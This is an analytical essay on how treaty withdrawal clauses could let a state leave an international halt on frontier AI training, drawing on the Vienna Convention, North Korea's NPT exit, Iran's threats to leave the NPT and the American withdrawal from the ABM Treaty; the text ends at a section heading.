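# Treaty withdrawal clauses as a unilateral exit from an international AI halt

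## What a withdrawal clause is and how often states use one

A withdrawal clause is an article of a treaty that lets one party end its own obligations without the others' consent. It usually appears near the end of the treaty, with the provisions on signature and entry into force. Lawyers also call withdrawal "denunciation". Withdrawal clauses have become an issue in AI policy because some proposals would have governments agree to stop developing the most capable AI systems. Such an agreement needs a rule for deciding when the halt ends, and a right to withdraw lets a government that dislikes the decision leave the agreement.

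Suppose twelve states have joined a treaty under which the halt ends only if nine of them vote to end it. One state calls the vote and loses. It then notifies the other eleven that it will leave the treaty in six months, which the treaty allows. After those six months it may train whatever it likes, while the other eleven remain under the halt. Whether the vote mattered depends on how long leaving takes and what consequences it has for the state that leaves, both of which depend largely on how the treaty is drafted.

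An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop or cap the training of more capable AI systems. Training is the stage at which a developer produces a model by running a very large amount of computation on specialized chips. A halt could forbid training runs above a set size and leave existing models in use. Size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. The lifting rule is the treaty's procedure for ending or relaxing the halt, such as consensus or a supermajority vote. No AI halt was in force in December 2026, so the evidence on how states would leave one comes by analogy from other treaties.

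### The default rules

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the general law on withdrawing from treaties. Its withdrawal rules are mostly defaults, which apply only where negotiators haven't written their own terms into a treaty.

Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty either "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty", which in practice means under its withdrawal clause, or "at any time by consent of all the parties". A state that has just lost a vote is unlikely to get unanimous consent. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that an attempt to leave without meeting the clause's conditions has no legal effect, so the state is still a party and may be in breach if it stops performing.

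If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may leave, unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow exit or a right to exit "may be implied by the nature of the treaty". A state that relies on either exception must give twelve months' notice.

Helfer traces the vagueness of "nature" to a disagreement among the drafters. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to sort treaties by subject. He listed trade agreements, alliances and technical cooperation in scientific matters among those a state could leave. Boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties were to continue indefinitely. The proposal split the Commission, and the present wording was the compromise. An AI halt looks much more like disarmament than scientific cooperation, so parties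 to a halt with no withdrawal clause probably could not withdraw unilaterally, although a government that wanted to leave could use the vague wording to argue that it had the right.

North Korea tested the presumption in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave. The omission was deliberate, since the drafters had put exit clauses in other human rights treaties of the same period. The UN Secretary-General relied on Article 54 to conclude that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented, and Denmark wrote that it did not. North Korea gave way, at least formally, and sent the Committee a long-overdue report in 2000.

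Other governments have left international organizations without an exit clause to rely on. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, recounts that Indonesia left the United Nations this way in 1965, as the Soviet Union and eight allies had left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. This precedent is encouraging for international organizations but a poor one for an AI halt, because a returning state can pay back dues but has no comparable way to undo a few years of AI training.

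Treaties very rarely ban withdrawal outright. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits it. The nearest example in his 2005 article is the 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, under which the lease runs until Cuba and the United States agree to change it or the United States abandons the base.

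Under Article 62, a state can instead argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the treaty still requires of them. Helfer writes that international law construes such claims narrowly and treats most unilateral departures from a treaty as breaches. A state that had lost a vote on lifting an AI halt would find this argument especially hard to make. Progress in AI is the reason for the halt, so the state could hardly call that progress unforeseen, and losing votes is a normal part of any voting rule.

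Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from performing the treaty only from the date it takes effect. The state remains fully bound until then, and its exit does not cancel rights, duties or liabilities that arose earlier. A government that gave notice and began a forbidden training run the same week would therefore breach the treaty and remain answerable for the breach after leaving. When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept jurisdiction over what the state had done before its exit took effect. Duties under customary international law also survive an exit, but no customary rule forbids training AI models, so none would hold a state to the halt after it left.

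### Leaving, breaking, suspending and amending

Political scientists often call both withdrawal and cheating "defection". Helfer objects that they have different consequences, and the difference matters a good deal to an outvoted state choosing between them.

A state that breaches a treaty, often in secret, remains a party. It keeps its seat and is still subject to any penalties the treaty contains. If the breach is serious enough, the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with that state alone or among all parties. Withdrawal is public and lawful. Once it takes effect, the remaining parties cannot use the treaty's sanctions against the state for what it does next. Because withdrawal is not a breach, they also cannot use it to excuse their own non-performance. They can still act outside the treaty, for instance through trade measures. The departing state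 loses its delegates, its access to the treaty's monitoring and dispute bodies and, under an AI halt, its vote on when the others may resume.

Helfer expected a government that follows the withdrawal procedure and explains its decision to suffer relatively little harm to its standing, though he thought that abandoning a large package of obligations could do more lasting damage than a single breach. *Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Averell Schmidt, examines 222 cases in which a state was the first to withdraw from a multilateral treaty, and compares the remaining members with similar states that had never joined. Schmidt counted how many treaties each state went on to ratify that the withdrawing state already belonged to. Over seven years, the count for remaining members fell by 7.9% relative to the non-members, whose behavior did not detectably change. For an average treaty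 with about 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the 368 Schmidt would otherwise have expected.

The effect was larger for prominent exits, and exits from economic and security treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects, so an exit from an AI halt would presumably do more damage than the average exit. But a government that believed it could develop a decisive technology first would be very unlikely to stay in the halt for the sake of 29 ratifications. Only something more serious than the usual diplomatic damage could deter it.

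Suspension is milder than either course. The state stops performing some or all of its obligations for a time but remains a party, under an escape or derogation clause. The GATT, the old world trade agreement, had one for governments whose producers suffered serious injury from unexpected imports. States used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. A halt agreement could have a similar clause, such as a right to resume one category of training for a year under inspection, but this would be unusual. In the random sample of treaties that Koremenos (2016) analyzes in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the average agreement has a withdrawal provision and no escape clause.

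Amendment changes a treaty's obligations through whatever collective procedure the treaty sets out, and termination ends the treaty for everyone. Using the lifting rule would be a collective act of this kind. Withdrawal removes one state from the treaty and normally leaves it in force among the rest. But if a treaty has only two parties, as an AI halt between just the United States and China would, one side's withdrawal ends it.

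Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only from a treaty as a whole, unless its text or the other parties allow otherwise. Without such an exception, a government could not abandon a halt treaty's cap on training and keep its right to inspect its rivals' data centers.

### The parts of a clause

Helfer argues that negotiators include withdrawal clauses as a form of insurance. A government unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and to accept demanding terms, if it can leave later. But the clause also makes members' promises less credible, and states that fear their partners may leave put less effort into complying. If the conditions on exit are too loose, governments leave whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and if they are too tight, some states never sign, or sign and then break the treaty when the burden grows. Helfer doubts that negotiators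 can strike this balance precisely. It is harder still for an AI halt, because the states most likely to want an exit are also the ones whose membership matters most to the halt.

From the United Nations' and other organizations' handbooks for treaty drafters, Helfer drew six types of provision:

1. A party may leave at any time.
2. No party may leave for a fixed number of years, counted from the treaty's entry into force or from that party's own ratification.
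3. Parties may leave only at fixed intervals.
4. A party may leave only on a single occasion, which the treaty identifies by date or by some event.
5. A party leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement.
6. The treaty contains nothing on the matter, and the default rules apply.

Under a treaty that allowed exits only every fifth year, the outvoted state in the example would have to wait almost five years if it lost its vote just after one of those dates. If the parties could leave at any time, it would have to wait only for the notice period to end.

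A notice period is the time between when a state announces its withdrawal and when the withdrawal takes legal effect. Most clauses have one, commonly of six or twelve months, which gives the other parties time to negotiate, retaliate or prepare. Some treaties also have an initial lock-in period, during which no party may give notice. The lock-in expires, but the notice period applies to every withdrawal for as long as the treaty lasts. Under an AI halt, the value of a notice period depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build the prohibited system once it decides to. Six months' warning helps the other parties a lot if the withdrawing state needs three years to build the system, but very little if it needs eight weeks.

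A state can also revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the exit takes effect, under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention. South Africa and the Gambia both did so after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court. The United States has used notice as a bargaining tool. It denounced the Warsaw Convention on air travel to force a change in the rules on airline liability, then revoked its notice when it got what it wanted. An outvoted government could try the same on a lifting rule, giving notice in the hope of a second vote.

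The clause also specifies who receives the notice. For a multilateral treaty, this is commonly the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the official text and records who has joined. The notice is usually a short formal letter that gives the date of departure but no reasons, since the great majority of clauses require none.

Some treaties have a survival clause, which keeps certain obligations in force for a set time after a party leaves. The best-known examples are in investment treaties, which often protect existing investors for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 instead delay the exit itself. A state at war may give notice, but its exit takes effect only once there is peace and protected persons have been released and repatriated. An AI halt treaty could similarly delay an exit until, for example, inspectors had finished an inventory of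 the departing state's chips.

Arms control treaties use their own kind of withdrawal clause, the extraordinary-events clause, which differs from the usual kind by requiring a state to give reasons for leaving. Helfer's example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Article XV lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty have ...". The party must describe those events in its notice.

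The word "decides" makes this test less demanding than it looks, because the state that wants to leave applies it. The lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972 that this state alone answers all three questions (whether the events are extraordinary, whether they concern the treaty's subject, and whether supreme interests are in danger). Lawyers call such a condition self-judging. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under Article XV in 2002. North Korea invoked a similarly worded clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If an AI halt used the same formula, an outvoted government could cite a rival's suspected cheating or a leap in chip design, and the other parties could not block its departure by disagreeing.

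### How often states leave

Withdrawal clauses are common, though less so in security treaties. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties registered with the United Nations and found an exit clause in 60% of them. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90%. Most of the 142 treaties are bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral ones.

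Koremenos and Nau found that the most common notice periods were six and twelve months. They also found that notice periods tend to be longer when a treaty addresses an enforcement problem, in which each party would gain by cheating while the others comply. Lock-in periods tend to be longer when the treaty addresses a commitment problem, in which a government may later be tempted to break its own promise. An AI halt would face severe versions of both problems. If its drafters followed the usual practice, they would include a long notice period and a long lock-in period.

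Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications in the same period. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about every ten days. Relative to the growing total number of ratifications, the rate of exit held steady or fell slightly, so the raw numbers are not evidence that states were becoming less committed to treaties.

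Withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost even one party. Helfer infers that a few treaties turned out badly for many members at once. That is plausible, but the count of 1,547 exits is not quite comparable with the 191 treaties, because it includes departures from treaties as old as 1900 and the 191 are all postwar. Older postwar treaties were also more likely to have lost a party. Of the 265 concluded in the first five postwar years, 37 (14%) had lost one by 2004.

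Two other counts give quite different totals, mainly because they count different things. Schmidt found 1,430 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, close to Helfer's number, but kept only the 572 in which one state left while others remained bound. The rest were cooperative in some way. The members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, and governments left the GATT because they were joining the World Trade Organization. Greece dropped several economic agreements in 1981 because it was entering the European Economic Community, which already belonged to them. The figure of 572 is more relevant to the question of an outvoted state leaving a halt, and it is small compared with the 74,255 ratifications Schmidt set beside it, a total that includes accessions, acceptances and successions.

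At the high end, Bang-Jensen's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The longer period explains some of the gap. The thesis also starts from all publicly registered treaties, so it probably includes exits from bilateral treaties, which Helfer and Schmidt leave out, and coordinated exits of the kind that Schmidt removes. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan are among the states that withdraw most often, even as a share of the treaties they belong to. These states are not known for contempt of international law, and many of their withdrawals may be more routine than defiant.

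None of these totals include states that stop complying without giving notice, because those states don't appear in the treaty records. Helfer also excluded treaties with no exit clause and notices that governments retracted before they took effect, so his data omit threats to withdraw that worked.

The biggest limitation of this evidence for an AI halt is that few of the exits concern security. Bang-Jensen found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labor or environmental ones. Of Schmidt's 222 first exits, 121 were from economic treaties and nine from security treaties. That is about one exit for every nine economic treaties in the data and one for every 27 security treaties. The security category also includes subjects such as narcotics and policing. The nine exclude the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because that treaty was bilateral. Nine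 cases are too few for a statistical forecast of how a state would behave under an AI halt, so the best evidence comes from studying individual departures closely.

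## North Korea and Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea's departure from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the closest precedent for a state leaving an AI halt to build what the halt forbids. The 1968 treaty allows five members to have nuclear weapons, and all the others promise never to acquire any. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice, and announced in 2003 that it was no longer a member. No other member has given notice, though Iran has threatened to for years and was still debating withdrawal in November 2026.

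### What the clause requires

The first paragraph of Article X lets each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The departing state must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events. Some secondary accounts give the notice period as six months, which was the period in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

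Article X does not bar a state from withdrawing while in breach of the treaty, and it imposes no duties on the state after it withdraws.

Some lawyers nevertheless think the right to leave is weaker than it looks, because a withdrawing state must notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. Parties to that treaty could leave without telling the Council or giving reasons. When American and Soviet negotiators borrowed the wording in 1967, they added both requirements. Brazil complained that the additions narrowed the right to withdraw. The Soviet delegate agreed, but defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it, by force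 if necessary, whenever it finds a threat to the peace.

They are probably right about the Council's powers, but those powers come from the UN Charter and would exist even if Article X had never mentioned the Council. The clause adds only advance notice and a written explanation. Any of the five permanent members can still veto a response, so the Council is unlikely to act against a departing state that one of them firmly supports.

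The second paragraph of Article X is the closest thing the NPT has to a rule for lifting its restrictions. The treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A government that disliked the result could have withdrawn under the first paragraph, but none did. That is mildly encouraging for an AI halt, but few of the parties in 1995 wanted to build a bomb, while several parties to an AI halt would probably want to resume training.

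### The notice of 1993

Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, inspections in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. By early 1993 the agency suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of sites its inspectors had not seen, and North Korea refused.

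On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it cited an American and South Korean military exercise and a demand for inspections, which it said rested on intelligence that the United States had fabricated. Most members of the Security Council found these reasons inadequate. Their opinion did not stop the three-month notice period from running, because Article X lets the withdrawing state decide for itself whether its reasons are sufficient.

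The other governments used that time. A United Nations chronology records that the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council. On May 11 the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply. Four of the five permanent members had seemed ready to go further and demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not build weapons, but China would not agree. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, suggests that China would not rule out a veto because it wanted to push the United States into negotiating.

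The United States negotiated, and on June 11, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it. The dispute continued, and the IAEA reports that North Korea allowed only limited inspections in 1993 and 1994. By the spring of 1994, the United States was preparing to attack the reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and reported that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to bargain.

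In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring and, according to NTI's summary of the terms, to remain a party to the NPT. In return, it would receive two power reactors from an international consortium by 2003, of a type less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil to cover part of its energy needs until then. The freeze held for about eight years, although American officials later said that North Korea had pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, for some of that time.

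### One remaining day

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to the enrichment work, and the fuel oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and the IAEA's board passed a resolution against the country on January 6, 2003.

Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving. The government's statement, in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), blamed a "vicious hostile policy" by the United States and said the country's supreme interests were gravely threatened. The exit would take effect the next day. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993, and was now only ending what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as a ten-year "moratorium" on that withdrawal.

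In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003), Ambassador Pak Gil Yon said that his country had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and wanted nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes such as electricity. His government also declared itself free of its safeguards agreement, since the standard agreement lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT. By leaving the treaty, North Korea removed the legal basis for the inspections that would have tested the ambassador's claim.

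The Security Council had not discussed the letter when the withdrawal was supposed to take effect. UN News (2003) quoted an official who expected consultations "sometime next week". China again preferred negotiation and, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, blocked even a requirement that North Korea keep complying while the Council considered its reasons. China hosted talks from April 2003, which later grew to include the United States, Russia, Japan and both Koreas.

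North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006, and five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT, and required it to abandon its nuclear weapons and comply with the obligations of a party to the treaty. It also banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods, and goods for its nuclear and missile programs. The Council was therefore able to respond firmly, but it did so 45 months after the announcement, when North Korea already had a working weapon.

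The sanctions have not made North Korea disarm or return to the treaty. It has tested six nuclear weapons and is thought to have dozens of warheads, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). In May 2026, while the NPT's members were meeting in New York, North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind the country and that outside pressure would not change its status as a nuclear-armed state.

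### Whether North Korea ever left

By North Korea's account, its NPT membership ended on January 11, 2003. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* counted a fresh three months from the new announcement and put the date at April 10. VOA reported that when those three months ended, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because it had not followed the proper procedure.

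Bunn and Timerbaev, who had worked on the NPT for the American and Soviet sides, point out that North Korea could not rely on the other parties' unanimous consent, since some of them objected. It therefore had to rely on Article X, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that only one day of notice remained. If the days before a suspension still counted, any member could give notice once, suspend it on the eighty-ninth day, and then be able to leave on a day's notice at any time. However, neither Article X nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending a notice. The Convention covers only revocation, a word North Korea had carefully avoided.

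The case that North Korea is still a party today is weaker. Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently felt no need to give reasons in 2003 because it regarded its action as completing the 1993 withdrawal. But its public statement of January 10 contained grievances much like those in the 1993 notice. By April 10, 2003, every government had known of the withdrawal and those grievances for three months. The remaining defects were formal, such as the possible lack of proper notice to each party.

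The other parties to the treaty have never ruled on whether North Korea has left it. At a preparatory meeting in the spring of 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody would have to decide whether to display it, and the practice continued at later meetings. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) still listed the country's status among the open issues for that year's conference. The wording of Resolution 1718 fits either view, since North Korea could "retract" its announcement without ever having left, but could "return" only if it had.

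Either answer on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid would be awkward for the treaty's parties. Accepting it would confirm that a state can break the treaty, leave when inspectors catch it, and bear no responsibility for what it builds afterward. Rejecting it would leave them with a nuclear-armed member in open breach that they would need to deal with. A ruling might also have made it harder to hold talks aimed at bringing North Korea back. The parties run their conferences by consensus, so a few governments could have blocked a decision anyway. The ambiguity does them little harm, because North Korea would have the same warheads either way.

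Drafters of an AI halt treaty could avoid much of this dispute by adding one sentence providing that if a state suspends or revokes its withdrawal notice, the notice lapses and any later withdrawal requires a full new notice period.

### Leaving with what membership provided

North Korea's withdrawal exposed a wider weakness in the NPT. The treaty offers its members assistance with civilian nuclear technology, and governments have usually read it as allowing them to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium as long as they don't make weapons from them. A state can therefore lawfully come close to having a bomb, under inspection and with foreign help. It can then withdraw on three months' notice and use the same plants and engineers to build one.

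North Korea is an imperfect example because an order to return everything it had gained through membership might have recovered very little. Bunn and Rhinelander note that the Soviet Union began training North Korean scientists in the 1950s, decades before North Korea joined the treaty, and also supplied an experimental reactor. The plutonium came from a reactor that North Korea had copied from a published British design, and the uranium probably came mostly from its own mines.

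The same problem would be worse under an AI halt. A frontier state by definition already has enough chips and expertise to resume training by itself, so it would have acquired most of what it needs before the treaty existed. A rule requiring states to return what other members supplied would constrain a country that had received chips as a benefit of joining, but it would hardly constrain the United States or China.

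In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Park argues that the treaty and the IAEA exposed North Korea's violations and gave other governments grounds to respond, even though they could not stop it from leaving. That seems right for the years before 2003. But the value of detection depends on how governments respond, and a state that leaves the treaty also ends the inspections that could detect further violations.

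### Attempts to tighten Article X

Amending Article X was never a realistic option. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. It takes effect only after enough parties ratify it, and then only for those that have ratified, so a government could keep the old exit by not ratifying. Reformers therefore looked for ways to deter withdrawal without changing Article X.

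Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an automatic review by the Security Council. A panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted immediate inspections as well, ordered by the Council if necessary, to establish whether the departing state had complied with the treaty. Inspectors would then have a few weeks of access while the treaty still bound the state. Inspections could expose a state that was leaving to hide an earlier violation, but they would not stop one that was leaving openly in order to arm.

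Other proposals concerned what a withdrawing state would answer for and what it could keep. France argued in 2004 that a state should remain answerable for breaches it committed as a member, which is already the general rule under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. It added that the Council could forbid the state to use materials and equipment it had acquired from others as a member, and that these should go back to the suppliers. Germany preferred to leave the materials and equipment in place under safeguards that would continue indefinitely. It also wanted the parties to agree that a state in breach cannot withdraw.

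A rule against withdrawing while in breach would have applied to North Korea, which was in breach both times it announced its withdrawal. But somebody has to decide that a breach has occurred, and the IAEA's board and the Security Council are political bodies. The rule would also have made no practical difference to a government that was ready to ignore the treaty, because North Korea would have built its weapons as a member in breach instead of as a former member.

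A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed agreeing on the response to such a withdrawal in advance. The Security Council would declare that leaving the treaty to make weapons from materials or plants acquired as a member is a threat to the peace, and would be prepared to authorize escalating measures against any state that did so. The advantage is that governments would commit themselves before knowing whether a friend or a rival was leaving. But a general declaration does not bind the permanent members when they vote on a specific case.

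Resistance came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes Iran and makes up a majority of the NPT's members. In papers for the treaty's review conferences, held every five years, the group defended withdrawal as a sovereign right and objected to proposals that went beyond the text of Article X. Its members also complained that the nuclear powers kept asking for new restrictions on everyone else while neglecting their own promise, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament. The complaint has some merit, because states without nuclear weapons accepted an unequal treaty partly because they could leave it. Making withdrawal harder would change that bargain while barely affecting the nuclear powers.

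The 2005 review conference ended without agreement on substance. In September 2009 the Security Council took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously at a meeting chaired by President Obama. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left its safeguards agreement, and urged them to make buyers accept safeguards that would continue after the agreement ended.

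This was less than the reformers had wanted. "Without delay" commits the Council only to discuss a withdrawal, not to act on it, and the permanent members keep their veto. The export provisions are recommendations, which take effect only when suppliers write them into their contracts. American law has required such a right of return in nuclear cooperation agreements since 1978. The 64-point action plan that members agreed on at the 2010 review conference did not address withdrawal, and the wording of Article X has not changed since 1968.

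Supply contracts may be the most useful of these ideas for an AI halt, because they need no amendment or Council vote. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and their governments could attach conditions to each sale. The draft AI treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, would go further by requiring a departing state to give up its chips.

### Iran's threat to leave

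Iranian negotiators were hinting at withdrawal before 2005, but the threat became much more serious in June 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance (*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, The Jerusalem Post), and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. On June 16 foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. The United States joined the strikes on June 22. Parliament then passed a milder law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA but kept Iran in the treaty. When UN sanctions returned that September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran still had no intention of leaving.

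The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In a memorandum with the United States that June, Iran reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and pledged not to build nuclear weapons (Mamaev, 2026, *В Иране заявили, что не выходили из договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*). The 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ended on August 17 without one.

On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and given no updated account of its nuclear material. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access impossible. Russia and China condemned the decision, and the article describes Council action as unlikely because both have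 a veto.

A new withdrawal bill reached the leadership of Iran's parliament within two weeks. Its sponsor argued that, after two rounds of attacks, treaty membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, disagreed about the timing. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports his view that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing or even debating an exit before then could bring further harm. If a state can follow this order, finishing a forbidden system in secret and giving notice afterward, the notice comes too late to warn the other parties. The value of a notice period in an AI halt therefore depends on the inspections that accompany it.

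Iran's leaders have kept their threat to leave the NPT conditional. In September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said the decision depended on U.S. behavior, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He added that Iran still observed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. On November 1, he said new attacks could lead Iran to withdraw, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Calls to reconsider membership also came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, according to *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

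At a briefing on November 23, 2026, Baghaei said that Iran remained a party to the treaty and had not yet decided whether to leave, according to Ayna.az's *Rəsmi Tehran* (2026). The same day, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

If Iran gave notice, it could describe extraordinary events more easily than North Korea could, since two nuclear powers have bombed its safeguarded facilities. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* observes that an exit would put Iran on essentially the same legal footing as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose nuclear programs other states cannot challenge under the treaty. Iran already has part of what an exit would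 give it, because inspectors cannot enter the sites that matter most. Formal notice would start a three-month notice period in which an attack would be more likely, and Iran could no longer use the threat of withdrawal to bargain. Those are good reasons to keep threatening to leave without doing so, though another round of strikes could easily outweigh them.

### What three months bought

In 1993 the notice period worked about as well as could be hoped. It left time for a finding by the IAEA's board, a vote in the Security Council and direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The special inspections never took place, and an American offer did more to change North Korea's mind than the Council did. Still, the suspension kept North Korea in the treaty long enough for the 1994 deal, which froze its plutonium program for eight years.

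North Korea gave one day's notice of its withdrawal in 2003. Even if it owed three months' notice, the other governments let those months pass without adopting a resolution, and more than three years went by before the first nuclear test. The governments had time, but they lacked a response that China would accept and an offer that North Korea still wanted, and a longer notice period would have supplied neither. An AI halt might give its members much less time between a withdrawal and the finished AI system, so they would have to agree on their response before anyone gave notice.

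## The United States and Russia leave the ABM, INF and New START treaties

North Korea was poor and isolated when it announced its exit from the NPT. An AI halt would depend above all on the United States and China, which would be much harder for other governments to punish. The best evidence on how great powers leave treaties is the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but remained a party to it.

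### What the ABM Treaty limited

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay largely undefended against each other's missiles. They did so because a country that could shoot down incoming warheads would give its rival a reason to build enough of them to overwhelm the defense (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

Article I of the ABM Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) banned missile defense of a country's whole territory. Each side could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the two permitted areas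 to one for each side. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States shut down its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The ABM Treaty also had something close to a rule for lifting its restrictions. Either side could propose amendments, but both had to agree to them. In 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia for an amendment allowing the United States to base interceptors in Alaska to defend against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Russia refused. President George W. Bush's administration spent much of 2001 seeking Russian agreement to set the treaty aside, without success. The United States had in effect lost a vote under a consensus rule, and it turned to the withdrawal clause.

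### The notice of December 2001

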